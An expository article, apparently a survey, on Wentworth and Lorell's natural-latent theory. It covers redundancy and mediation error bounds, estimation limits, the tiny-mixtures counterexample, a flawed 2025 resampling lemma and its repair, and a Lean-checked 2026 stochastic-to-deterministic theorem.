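$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \approx s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} h(\Phi(z))\,dz \approx 0.0158 \times 2.61 \approx 0.041 \text{ bits}.$$

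Predicting the first median from the second batch is harder because both batches contain sampling error. This makes the effective standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large and raises the uncertainty from 0.041 to 0.058 bits. The sharper bound is therefore too high by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the simpler one by a factor of $2\sqrt2$. More flips don't change these factors, but the uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

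The median is a redundant latent but not a natural one. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. More detailed summaries of the first batch mediate better but are harder to predict from the second:

| Latent, computed from the first batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Fraction of heads, in ten equal bins | 0.44 | 1.0 |
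| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

### More than two observables

If every observable nearly determines $\Lambda'$ by itself, extra observables don't worsen the bound, because the proof needs only two and we can pick the pair that gives the smallest bound. However, many latents depend on evidence spread over many observables. For example, a single coin flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which side has the majority among all 2,000 flips.

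An earlier version of the theory used a weaker condition, which requires only that leaving out any one observable makes little difference. The proof then has to remove the observables one at a time and adds an error for each. For an exact mediator $\Lambda$ and a latent $\Lambda'$ computed from all $n$ observables, the chain rule gives

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \sum_{i=1}^n H(\Lambda' \mid \text{all observables except } X_i).$$

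Let $\Lambda'$ be the overall majority, with a tie counting as heads, and treat each of the 2,000 flips as a separate observable. One flip can change the result only if exactly 999 of the other 1,999 are heads. This happens with probability 1/2,000, and the missing flip then provides about one bit of information about the majority. Each term in the sum is therefore 0.0005 bits, but the 2,000 terms add up to 1 bit. The majority has only 1 bit of entropy, so the bound is uninformative.

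Grouping the flips into two batches of 1,000 solves the problem. Each batch leaves about 0.029 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, which gives a bound of 0.058 bits, compared with a true value of 0.029. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping in general, because each group can contain enough evidence to determine the latent, and the proof then adds only two redundancy errors.

### When both errors can be small

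For some distributions, no latent comes close to satisfying both conditions. For example, two flips of a coin with unknown bias have no good natural latent because neither flip gives enough information about the bias. More data does not always help, as the coin table shows.

Two older measures of shared information explain why exact natural latents are rare. Gács–Körner common information is the most information one can compute from either observable alone while always getting the same answer from both. Wyner common information is the least information a latent must contain to make the observables independent given that latent. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and one per cent of noise is enough to make them differ.

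How much this matters depends on what the observables share. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy that is wrong one per cent of the time. No exact natural latent exists, but $X_1$ is a good approximate one, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.08 bits. The redundancy error approaches zero as the noise does.

Continuous quantities behave differently. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out how small the errors can be for two Gaussian observables with correlation $\rho$. It measures redundancy error by $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1)$, which can't exceed $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$, so its lower limits also apply to the errors in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The argument starts from an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution:

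$$I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term is the mediation error. For a given mediation error, the total is smallest when the latent contains as little information about the observables as possible. Sula and Gastpar had already found this minimum for Gaussians. If the unexplained dependence is equivalent to a correlation of $r$, the mediation error is $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-r^2}$, and the larger redundancy error is at least

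$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

For an exact mediator ($r = 0$), this limit approaches half a bit as the observables become more alike. Allowing some mediation error lowers the limit, but at $\rho = 0.9$ every latent still has at least one error of 0.18 bits or more. As $\rho$ approaches 1, this minimum rises to 0.21 bits, and it drops to zero only when the observables are identical.

The coin's bias has the same problem. After one long batch of flips, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of the estimated bias, which is worth half a bit however long the batches are. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times as an approximate natural latent, since either half of the rolls gives nearly the same estimate. This is reasonable if the error is compared with the total information. For the coin, half a bit is about a tenth of the information that 2,000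 flips give about the bias, and the share shrinks slowly with more flips. But the theorem uses the absolute error, which does not go to zero.

The theorem is most useful when the observables share discrete information and each contains ample evidence about it. Wentworth and Lorell give, as one example, a system that changes randomly over time. If one component almost certainly stays the same while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, that component is an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

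### What low conditional entropy means

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low conditional entropy may not imply other senses of "nearly determined", such as the existence of a function that usually gives the right value, but for latents with discrete values it does imply that such a function exists. By a standard inequality, the best guess of $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$ is wrong with a probability of at most half of $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ in bits. In the coin example, the bound of 0.12 bits therefore limits wrong guesses to 6 per cent, and the actual rate is 1.3 per cent.

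The reverse implication fails, because a guess can usually be right even when the conditional entropy is large. For example, if a guess is right 99 per cent of the time and the remaining cases are spread evenly over $2^{1000}$ values, the conditional entropy is about 10 bits.

Conditional entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart two values are, so mistaking 20 degrees for 21 counts as much as mistaking it for 500. It is an average, so one latent can have low conditional entropy given the other even if the two are unrelated in rare situations. The exact value of a continuous latent has infinite entropy, so one has to round it before applying the theorem, and rounding can add mediation error. Finally, the theorem doesn't limit how hard it is to compute one latent from the other.

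### Checking redundancy on samples

All of these results treat the distribution as known. With a finite sample, redundancy is the easier condition to check if we can compute or sample the value of $\Lambda'$ for each data point. We can train a model $q$ to predict $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone and measure its average loss $-\log_2 q(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ on new data. The expected loss is an upper bound on $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, so a low loss shows that the redundancy error is low. The bound still holds if the model predicts poorly, but it is looser.

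McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the sampling error for estimates of this kind. If the loss on a single example can't exceed $F$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average over $N$ new samples is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its expected value. Capping the loss at 10 bits and using 100,000 samples gives a margin of 0.05 bits at 99 per cent confidence. That is accurate enough for the theorem to be useful.

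### Why mediation is harder to check

The mediation error is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = H(X_1 \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda).$$

To show that it is small, we need an upper bound on the first entropy and a lower bound on the second. Prediction loss provides only upper bounds. If adding $X_2$ doesn't improve the predictions of $X_1$, the observables may share nothing more, or the model may have failed to find what they share. For example, two images might contain noise from the same pseudorandom generator with the same hidden seed. No ordinary model would detect the dependence, although the images share the whole seed.

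McAllester and Stratos prove that this is a limit of the data as well as of the models. No method that is valid for every distribution can reliably certify an entropy much above $2\ln N$ nats from $N$ samples. For a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. A million draws from $10^{14}$ equally likely items will almost certainly contain no repeats, so they look the same as draws from a far larger set. Images can have thousands of bits of entropy, in which case there is no useful upper bound on the mediation error without assumptions about the distribution.

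They suggest estimating both entropies by prediction loss and subtracting, though they acknowledge that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. On artificial Gaussian data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, this method gave 104, while methods based on lower bounds gave between 5 and 62. They tuned every method using the true value. On real text, the difference method estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value was zero, it gave $-2.4$ and $-2.6$ bits. An error of about 2.5 bits is small when measuring 100 bits of shared information, but far too large to confirm a mediation error of 0.1 bits.

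### Testing for conditional independence

Testing whether a latent mediates exactly is a less ambitious aim, but Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this too is impossible without assumptions if the latent is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects at most 5 per cent of the time under every distribution with conditional dependence, at any sample size. Failing to find dependence with such a test is therefore no evidence of mediation.

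A continuous latent almost never takes the same value twice, and its later decimal places can hold any amount of information. If the digits of $\Lambda$ from the thirtieth onward encode $X_1$, then $\Lambda$ determines $X_1$ and therefore mediates perfectly. But a tester who doesn't know the encoding sees only seemingly random digits and an apparent dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Shah and Peters point out that the result does not apply to a discrete latent with only a few possible values, where one can test for ordinary independence among the samples that share each value. If the observables also have few possible values, one can estimate the mediation error itself by counting how often each combination of values occurs.

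For continuous latents, one proposed test predicts single-number observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ from $\Lambda$ by regression and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the regressions are accurate enough, roughly meaning that the product of their mean squared errors falls faster than $1/n$. This assumption is easier to judge than conditional independence. The test can still miss forms of dependence that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated on average.

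Inaccurate regressions produce false alarms. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal $\Lambda$ plus independent noise, where $\Lambda$ and both noise terms have variance 1, and both regressions underestimate the slope by 10 per cent. Each prediction error then contains a tenth of $\Lambda$, which gives the two errors a correlation of about 0.01. With 100,000 samples this is about three standard errors from zero, so the test would reject a latent that mediates perfectly. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) identifies regression error as the main difficulty for tests of this type and for related kernel tests. It finds that choosing the kernel to detect more real dependence can also produce more false alarms, and that fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve the problem by itself.

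### Trained models

Nobody appears to have published measurements of both errors for a latent in a trained neural network. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* predicts that as two views of an object overlap less, their best shared concept will lose features one at a time instead of blurring gradually. The post suggests looking for this in learned representations but reports no test.

The closest related experiment comes from data compression. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajic, 2026) describes an image codec with three channels, trained to separate information that several vision tasks share from information that only one of them needs. The experiment shows that networks can learn a representation of shared information, but it does not test whether independently trained networks contain the same natural latents.

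Wentworth and Lorell have been cautious about applications. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them wrote that anyone applying the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions and language. They wanted to finish the underlying theory first.

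## Natural-latent bounds that failed and bounds that were repaired

Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a mediator nearly determines a redundant latent. The theorem allows errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions but requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the observables. That requirement is hard to relax, because two agents whose predictions differ by a tiny KL divergence can have natural latents that differ by millions of bits. The theorem also requires a latent with almost no private noise. For more than a year, nobody could prove that every noisy natural latent has a nearly noise-free counterpart with similar errors. A published proof failed in 2025, and a computer-checked proof succeeded in August 2026, though with a very large constant.

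### A channel that copies or scrambles

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) showed that, contrary to what had been hoped, two agents' natural latents can contain very different information even when their predictions are close in KL divergence. In its counterexample, a message of a million random bits, $X_1$, enters a channel, and a million bits, $X_2$, come out. The channel either copies the message, so $X_2 = X_1$, or scrambles it, so $X_2$ is random and independent of $X_1$. Alice gives scrambling a probability of $2^{-50}$, and Bob gives copying the same probability.

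Alice expects the two ends to match, and she considers any particular matching pair about $2^{50}$ times as likely as Bob does, so the KL divergence of Bob's predictions from hers is about 50 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits.

Alice can use the message $X_1$ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and $X_2$ determines it unless the channel scrambles, so the average remaining uncertainty is $2^{-50} \times 10^6$ bits, or about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$, which for him is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's contains none.

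For a message of $N$ bits and a minority hypothesis with probability $2^{-M}$, where $M$ is much smaller than $N$, the figures are roughly:

- errors in the natural latent conditions: $N\,2^{-M}$ bits;
- KL divergence in each direction: $M$ bits;
- difference in information between the latents: $N$ bits.

With $N = 2^{M/2}$, the errors shrink like $2^{-M/2}$ while the difference grows like $2^{M/2}$, exponentially in the KL divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold. But the errors are small only if $M$ is well above $\log_2 N$, so the example always involves a large divergence and doesn't show what happens when the divergence is close to zero.

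Unequal weights settle that case too. Bob still gives copying a probability of $2^{-50}$, but Alice now gives it a probability of one in 10,000. One natural latent for Alice is the message if the two ends match and a blank if they don't. Either end alone leaves 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about this latent, because all that remains unknown is whether the other end matches. The latent mediates almost perfectly and contains $10^{-4} \times 10^6 = 100$ bits on average. Bob's constant latent is still natural to within a billionth of a bit. Yet the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.0035 bits in one direction and 0.00014 in the other. Making the message a million times longer would raise the average content of Alice's latent to 100 million bits without changing either divergence, and Bob's mediation error would still be below 0.001 bits.

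Even a very small KL divergence does not guarantee similar natural latents. The difference between the latents comes entirely from an event that both agents consider unlikely but that carries a great deal of information when it happens.

### Ways around the counterexample

Some readers of the 2024 post replied that the two agents really disagree, so their concepts ought to differ. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can persuade a researcher to switch theories, even though it contains few bits compared with the system it describes. The reply is fair for the original example, in which turning Alice's view into Bob's takes 50 bits of evidence. It is less convincing for the version with unequal weights, where the agents would need to see many messages before the data favoured either of them.

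Another reply was that sensible agents would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, rather than look for a single latent that covers both. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and differ only in their odds. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution...* (2024) lends some support to this reply. It proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture in a suitably robust sense, it is natural over each distribution in the mixture. Bob's constant is not natural over the copying hypothesis, where it leaves a million bits of shared information unexplained, so it can't be robust in that sense. In the unequal version, the message-or-blank latent is natural for both agents, and a robustness requirement could give Bob a reason to prefer it to a constant.

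Wentworth and Lorell also considered replacing KL divergence with another measure of agreement, but they were reluctant because they want to combine their results with information theory and thermodynamics, where KL divergence is standard. The obvious substitute, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, would not help here, because it is only about 0.00005 bits between the agents' predictions in the unequal version. The largest log-ratio of the agents' probabilities would reflect the disagreement, much as it does for softmax classifiers, but a bound proportional to it would also fail. In the original example, this log-ratio is about 50 bits.

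Wentworth and Lorell found a more encouraging result by changing the latents. Each agent builds a latent by resampling, drawing a new $X_1$ given the actual $X_2$ and a new $X_2$ given the actual $X_1$. In the original example, Alice's resampled pair almost always reproduces the message, while Bob's is almost always noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the observables, but the agents nearly agree on what any given value of the latent would mean. If the resampled values match, both conclude that the channel copied that message. If they don't match, the agents' conclusions about the observables differ by about 100 bits, since Alice needs two separate 50-bit coincidences to explain what Bob regards as normal. Wentworth and Lorell don't know whether this generalises.

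They also suggested judging both agents' latents against one true distribution of the environment, which removes the problem by assumption. They now prefer to work around the problem with a version of the theory based on a universal prior, which favours hypotheses that short programs can express. They say tiny mixtures do no harm in this version. One reader objected that it doesn't really relax the assumption of agreement, because both agents observe the same data.

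### Latents that contain noise

The rest of the story concerns two agents who agree exactly. The theorem about mediators uses the deterministic form of redundancy, in which each observable nearly determines the latent. In the weaker, stochastic form, each observable alone says as much about the latent as all of them do together. For two observables, a stochastic natural latent has three errors:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1), \qquad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2).$$

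All three are small exactly when each of the three variables nearly mediates between the other two. A deterministic natural latent must have a small $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ in place of the last two. The two forms are related by

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1, X_2),$$

so they differ by the uncertainty about the latent that remains once both observables are known.

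Stochastic natural latents are easier to find than deterministic ones, but they support weaker conclusions. For example, the bias of the coin that Carol flips in two batches has stochastic redundancy errors of only about half a bit each, but its deterministic errors are infinite because no finite number of flips determines every decimal place. Alice can't expect to compute such a latent from Bob's. But another latent, such as a rounded estimate of the bias, may satisfy the deterministic conditions almost as well as the bias satisfies the stochastic ones.

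If the errors are exactly zero, such a latent always exists. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) states the key step as a "double Markov" lemma. If $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone each give the same distribution over $\Lambda$ as both together, then any values $x_1$ and $x_2$ that can occur together must give the same distribution over $\Lambda$. Linking the values that can occur together divides the possible pairs into separate blocks, each with one distribution over $\Lambda$. Either observable determines the block, and the block contains everything the observables reveal about $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ mediates exactly between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the block does too.

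The argument fails under any noise that makes every pair of values possible, because all the blocks then merge into one. The information in the block label is the Gács–Körner common information, which *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) describes as discontinuous. Wyner's measure is better behaved. The same paper quotes a lemma that an exact mediator with total stochastic redundancy error at most $\delta$ exists if and only if the Wyner common information exceeds the mutual information by at most $\delta$. The lemma gives a condition for a good stochastic latent to exist, but not for a good deterministic one.

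In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered \$500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most $\varepsilon$ implies the existence of a deterministic one with errors of roughly $\varepsilon$. They would accept $2\varepsilon$ or $3\varepsilon$, but the bound had to hold for both large and small errors and go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

### The proof of August 2025

Nobody claimed the prize, and four months later Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), with errors of at most $9\varepsilon$. It had two stages:

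1. Replace $\Lambda$ by a resampled latent $\Lambda'$, drawn from the distribution of $\Lambda$ given $X_2$ alone. Once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ says nothing more about $\Lambda'$, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. A separate lemma was supposed to keep the other two errors below $9\varepsilon$.
2. Among the latents that satisfy this condition exactly, take one whose errors can't be improved without making another error worse. Calculus then shows that certain overlapping values of the latent make identical predictions, so merging them costs nothing. After all such mergers, the latent is a deterministic function of the observables.

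*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) had proved the lemma for the first stage. The proof used a latent that is revealed only occasionally and is otherwise replaced by a blank. This scales down all the errors by the same factor, so it seems enough to prove the lemma for very small errors. When two distributions are nearly equal, their KL divergence is approximately proportional to a squared distance, and ordinary geometry applies. Three steps of length $\sqrt\varepsilon$ cover a distance of at most $3\sqrt\varepsilon$, and squaring this gives $9\varepsilon$.

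In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw while trying to improve the constant. The squared-distance approximation is accurate only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. If an outcome has a probability of 0.002 under one distribution and 0.001 under the other, showing blanks most of the time might reduce these to 0.000002 and 0.000001, but their ratio would still be 2.

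Both the lemma and its proof are wrong. Gillen and Harwood found a distribution in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10, and Lorell and Wentworth then found a family in which the factor grows without limit. A small example shows why. Two fire alarms are almost always silent. The second rings with a small probability $q$, and when it does, the first rings with probability 1/2. The first never rings alone. Let $\Lambda$ record whether the first alarm rings. This latent has no mediation error, and the first alarm's state, $X_1$, determines it. The only error comes from inferring $\Lambda$ from the second alarm alone. When the second alarm rings, one bit of uncertainty about $\Lambda$ remains, so the error is $q$ bits.

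Now resample $\Lambda$ from the second alarm. Whenever that alarm rings, $\Lambda'$ is the result of a new coin flip, independent of what the first alarm actually did. With probability $q/4$, the second alarm rings, the first is silent and $\Lambda'$ is "ring". Someone who hears only the first alarm's silence would be extremely surprised by this value, since they think it has a probability of about $q/4$. The redundancy error for $X_1$ is now

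$$I(\Lambda'; X_2 \mid X_1) \approx \frac{q}{4}\Bigl(\log_2\frac1q + 1.44\Bigr),$$

which is more than $9q$ once $q$ is below about one in 25 billion, and has no upper limit as a multiple of $q$. (The lemma also assumed that every combination of observables is possible, but giving the missing combination a negligible probability hardly changes the figures.) By symmetry, the mediation error is the same size, so both of the lemma's uses in the proof fail.

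Lorell and Wentworth at first thought there was a more than 80 per cent chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The damage was more limited. They adopted deterministic redundancy in their 2025 paper on natural latents partly because they believed that doing so lost no generality, but the paper's theorems don't depend on that belief.

The alarm example doesn't settle the original question, because its $\Lambda$ is already deterministic. It only rules out resampling as a way to settle it.

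### Repairing the resampling step

Part of the lemma survives under KL divergence. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the error in predicting $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and $\varepsilon_2$ the error in predicting it from $X_2$ alone. Let $P$ be the original joint distribution, $P_1$ the version in which the latent is drawn from $X_1$ alone, and $R$ the version that predicts it from $X_1$ by first guessing $X_2$ and then drawing the latent from that guess. Lorell and Wentworth proved that

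$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel P_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \parallel R) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon_2$ because averaging two sets of distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. This bound averages over the original distribution, in which $\Lambda$ never contradicts the first alarm. The false lemma needed an average over the resampled distribution, where such contradictions occur.

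At the end of October, Lorell repaired the lemma itself by measuring every error with JS divergence. If the original errors are $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, resampling from $X_2$ gives errors

$$\varepsilon_2' = 0, \qquad \varepsilon_1' \le \bigl(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_1}\bigr)^2, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{med}}' \le \bigl(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{med}}}\bigr)^2.$$

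Each of these bounds is at most five times the sum of the original errors. If the original errors all equal $\varepsilon$, each bound is $9\varepsilon$, as in the failed lemma.

The geometric argument now works because the square root of the JS divergence is a true distance. The resampled distribution is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$ from the original, which is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$ from $P_1$, which is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$ from $R$. The resampled distribution is therefore within $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$ of $R$, which bounds $\varepsilon_1'$. JS divergence also limits how much an unexpected outcome can add to the error. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, which gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does, so no log-ratio can exceed one bit. In the alarm example with a small $q$, the JS error is about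 $0.31q$ before resampling and $0.28q$ afterwards.

However, the repaired result no longer fits the rest of the theory. JS divergence never exceeds one bit, even between distributions over millions of bits, and errors in independent parts of a system don't add up as they do under KL divergence. The proofs about translation between agents rely heavily on KL divergence's additivity. Lorell was unsure whether to switch everything to JS divergence. The repair covered only the first stage of the 2025 proof, and the question about KL errors and entropies remained open.

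### Evidence that the conjecture was true

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) looked for counterexamples to the conjecture and found none. They compared the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one, scoring each by the sum of its three errors.

Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is $I(X_1; X_2)$. A copy of $X_1$ mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$, and a copy of $X_2$ likewise has an error of $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$. Some deterministic latent therefore always has a total error of at most

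$$\min\bigl\{I(X_1; X_2),\; H(X_1 \mid X_2),\; H(X_2 \mid X_1)\bigr\}.$$

The constant works well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy works well when they are nearly identical. The hard cases lie in between. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a report of it that is wrong 11 per cent of the time. The constant and the copy then each have an error of half a bit. A noisy latent can have a smaller error. When the two observables agree, this latent equals their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fresh coin flip.

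| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Sum of redundancy errors (bits) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy common value | 0.07 | 0.21 (stochastic) | 0.275 |

The ratio of 0.50 to 0.275 is 1.82, which matches the largest ratio Gillen and Harwood found for two binary observables. With three values per observable, long automated searches reached about 1.79, apart from a few higher ratios caused by optimiser failures. Gillen and Harwood considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but noted that searches become much less reliable as the number of values grows.

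For fair coin flips, they found a formula for a candidate for the best stochastic latent and confirmed that no small change improves it, but they did not rule out a better latent far from it.

They also hoped to prove the general case by showing that the best stochastic error is never much smaller than the minimum above. A reader pointed out a counterexample in which two strings of $2k$ random bits share their first $k$ bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, so the best stochastic error is zero, but all three quantities in the minimum equal $k$ bits.

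### The theorem of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, there is a function $\Gamma = f(X_1, X_2)$ such that every latent $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\bigl[I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2)\bigr],$$

with $C = 1771$. The constant is the same for every distribution and doesn't depend on how many values the observables can take. So if the stochastic errors approach zero, the best deterministic errors do too, at least in proportion.

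Lorell had spent about a month using language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean beforehand, and derived that version from Lorell's with a little extra code. This rules out the main remaining risk with such proofs, that the checked statement differs from the intended one. But the proof is so convoluted that Lorell did not try to explain it in prose. It shows that $\Gamma$ exists but gives no practical way to find it.

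In the discussion that followed, contributors working with language models reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. A Lean proof posted in the same discussion shows that the constant must be at least 1.948. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, so the tests missed some slightly harder distributions. Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It covers both the strong form of redundancy, in which any single observable is enough, and the weak form, which leaves out one observable at a time.

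### Why the bound adds the errors together

The theorem compares total errors, so $\Gamma$ may have a larger mediation error than $\Lambda$, offset by a smaller redundancy error. The theorem would be false if it required $\Gamma$ to mediate at least as well as $\Lambda$ and allowed its redundancy error to grow by at most a constant factor.

In the earlier example of a coin flip and a report that is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the two observables share half a bit of information. Let $\Lambda$ equal $X_1$ with probability 0.01, independently of everything else, and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 99 per cent of half a bit, or 0.495 bits, and its total redundancy error is 1 per cent of half a bit, or 0.005 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is slightly too much, so $\Gamma$ can't be constant. But every function that isn't constant has a total redundancy error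 of at least half a bit. The four possible pairs of values can be arranged in a square so that neighbours share a value of $X_1$ or of $X_2$. If $\Gamma$ takes more than one value, it must change at least twice around the square, and each change adds a quarter of a bit to the total redundancy error.

The redundancy error has therefore grown by a factor of 100. If $\Lambda$ showed the value with probability 0.0001, the factor would be 10,000. Unlike a deterministic latent, which must use one option or the other, a noisy latent can mix the two in any proportion. The total error is 0.5 bits for both $\Lambda$ and the constant. Allowing $\Gamma$ an extra 0.005 bits of mediation error would also have been enough to admit the constant.

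### What a constant of this size guarantees

Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent whose three errors total 0.01 bits. For each constant, the table gives the resulting guarantee and how small the total error would have to be for a guarantee of 0.1 bits.

| Constant | Total deterministic error guaranteed (bits) | Total stochastic error needed for 0.1 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1771 | 17.7 | 0.00006 |
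| 698 | 7.0 | 0.00014 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| 1.948 (no smaller constant is possible) | 0.019 | 0.05 |

If each of the three errors is 0.01 bits, the guarantees are three times as large.

With a constant of 96, the theorem about mediators then implies that any exact mediator Bob uses leaves at most 0.96 bits of uncertainty about $\Gamma$. This bound is useless for two binary observables, because a constant or a copy always has a total error of at most half a bit. But for two images that share thousands of bits, it would mean that Alice and Bob have nearly all of a large concept in common.

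The error in typical cases is probably much smaller than the guaranteed bound. For the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. The theorem with $C = 96$ therefore allows a deterministic latent to have an error of up to about 96 bits, far more than the information both batches contain about the bias. Rounding the first batch's fraction of heads into ten equal bins gives a total error of 1.44 bits.
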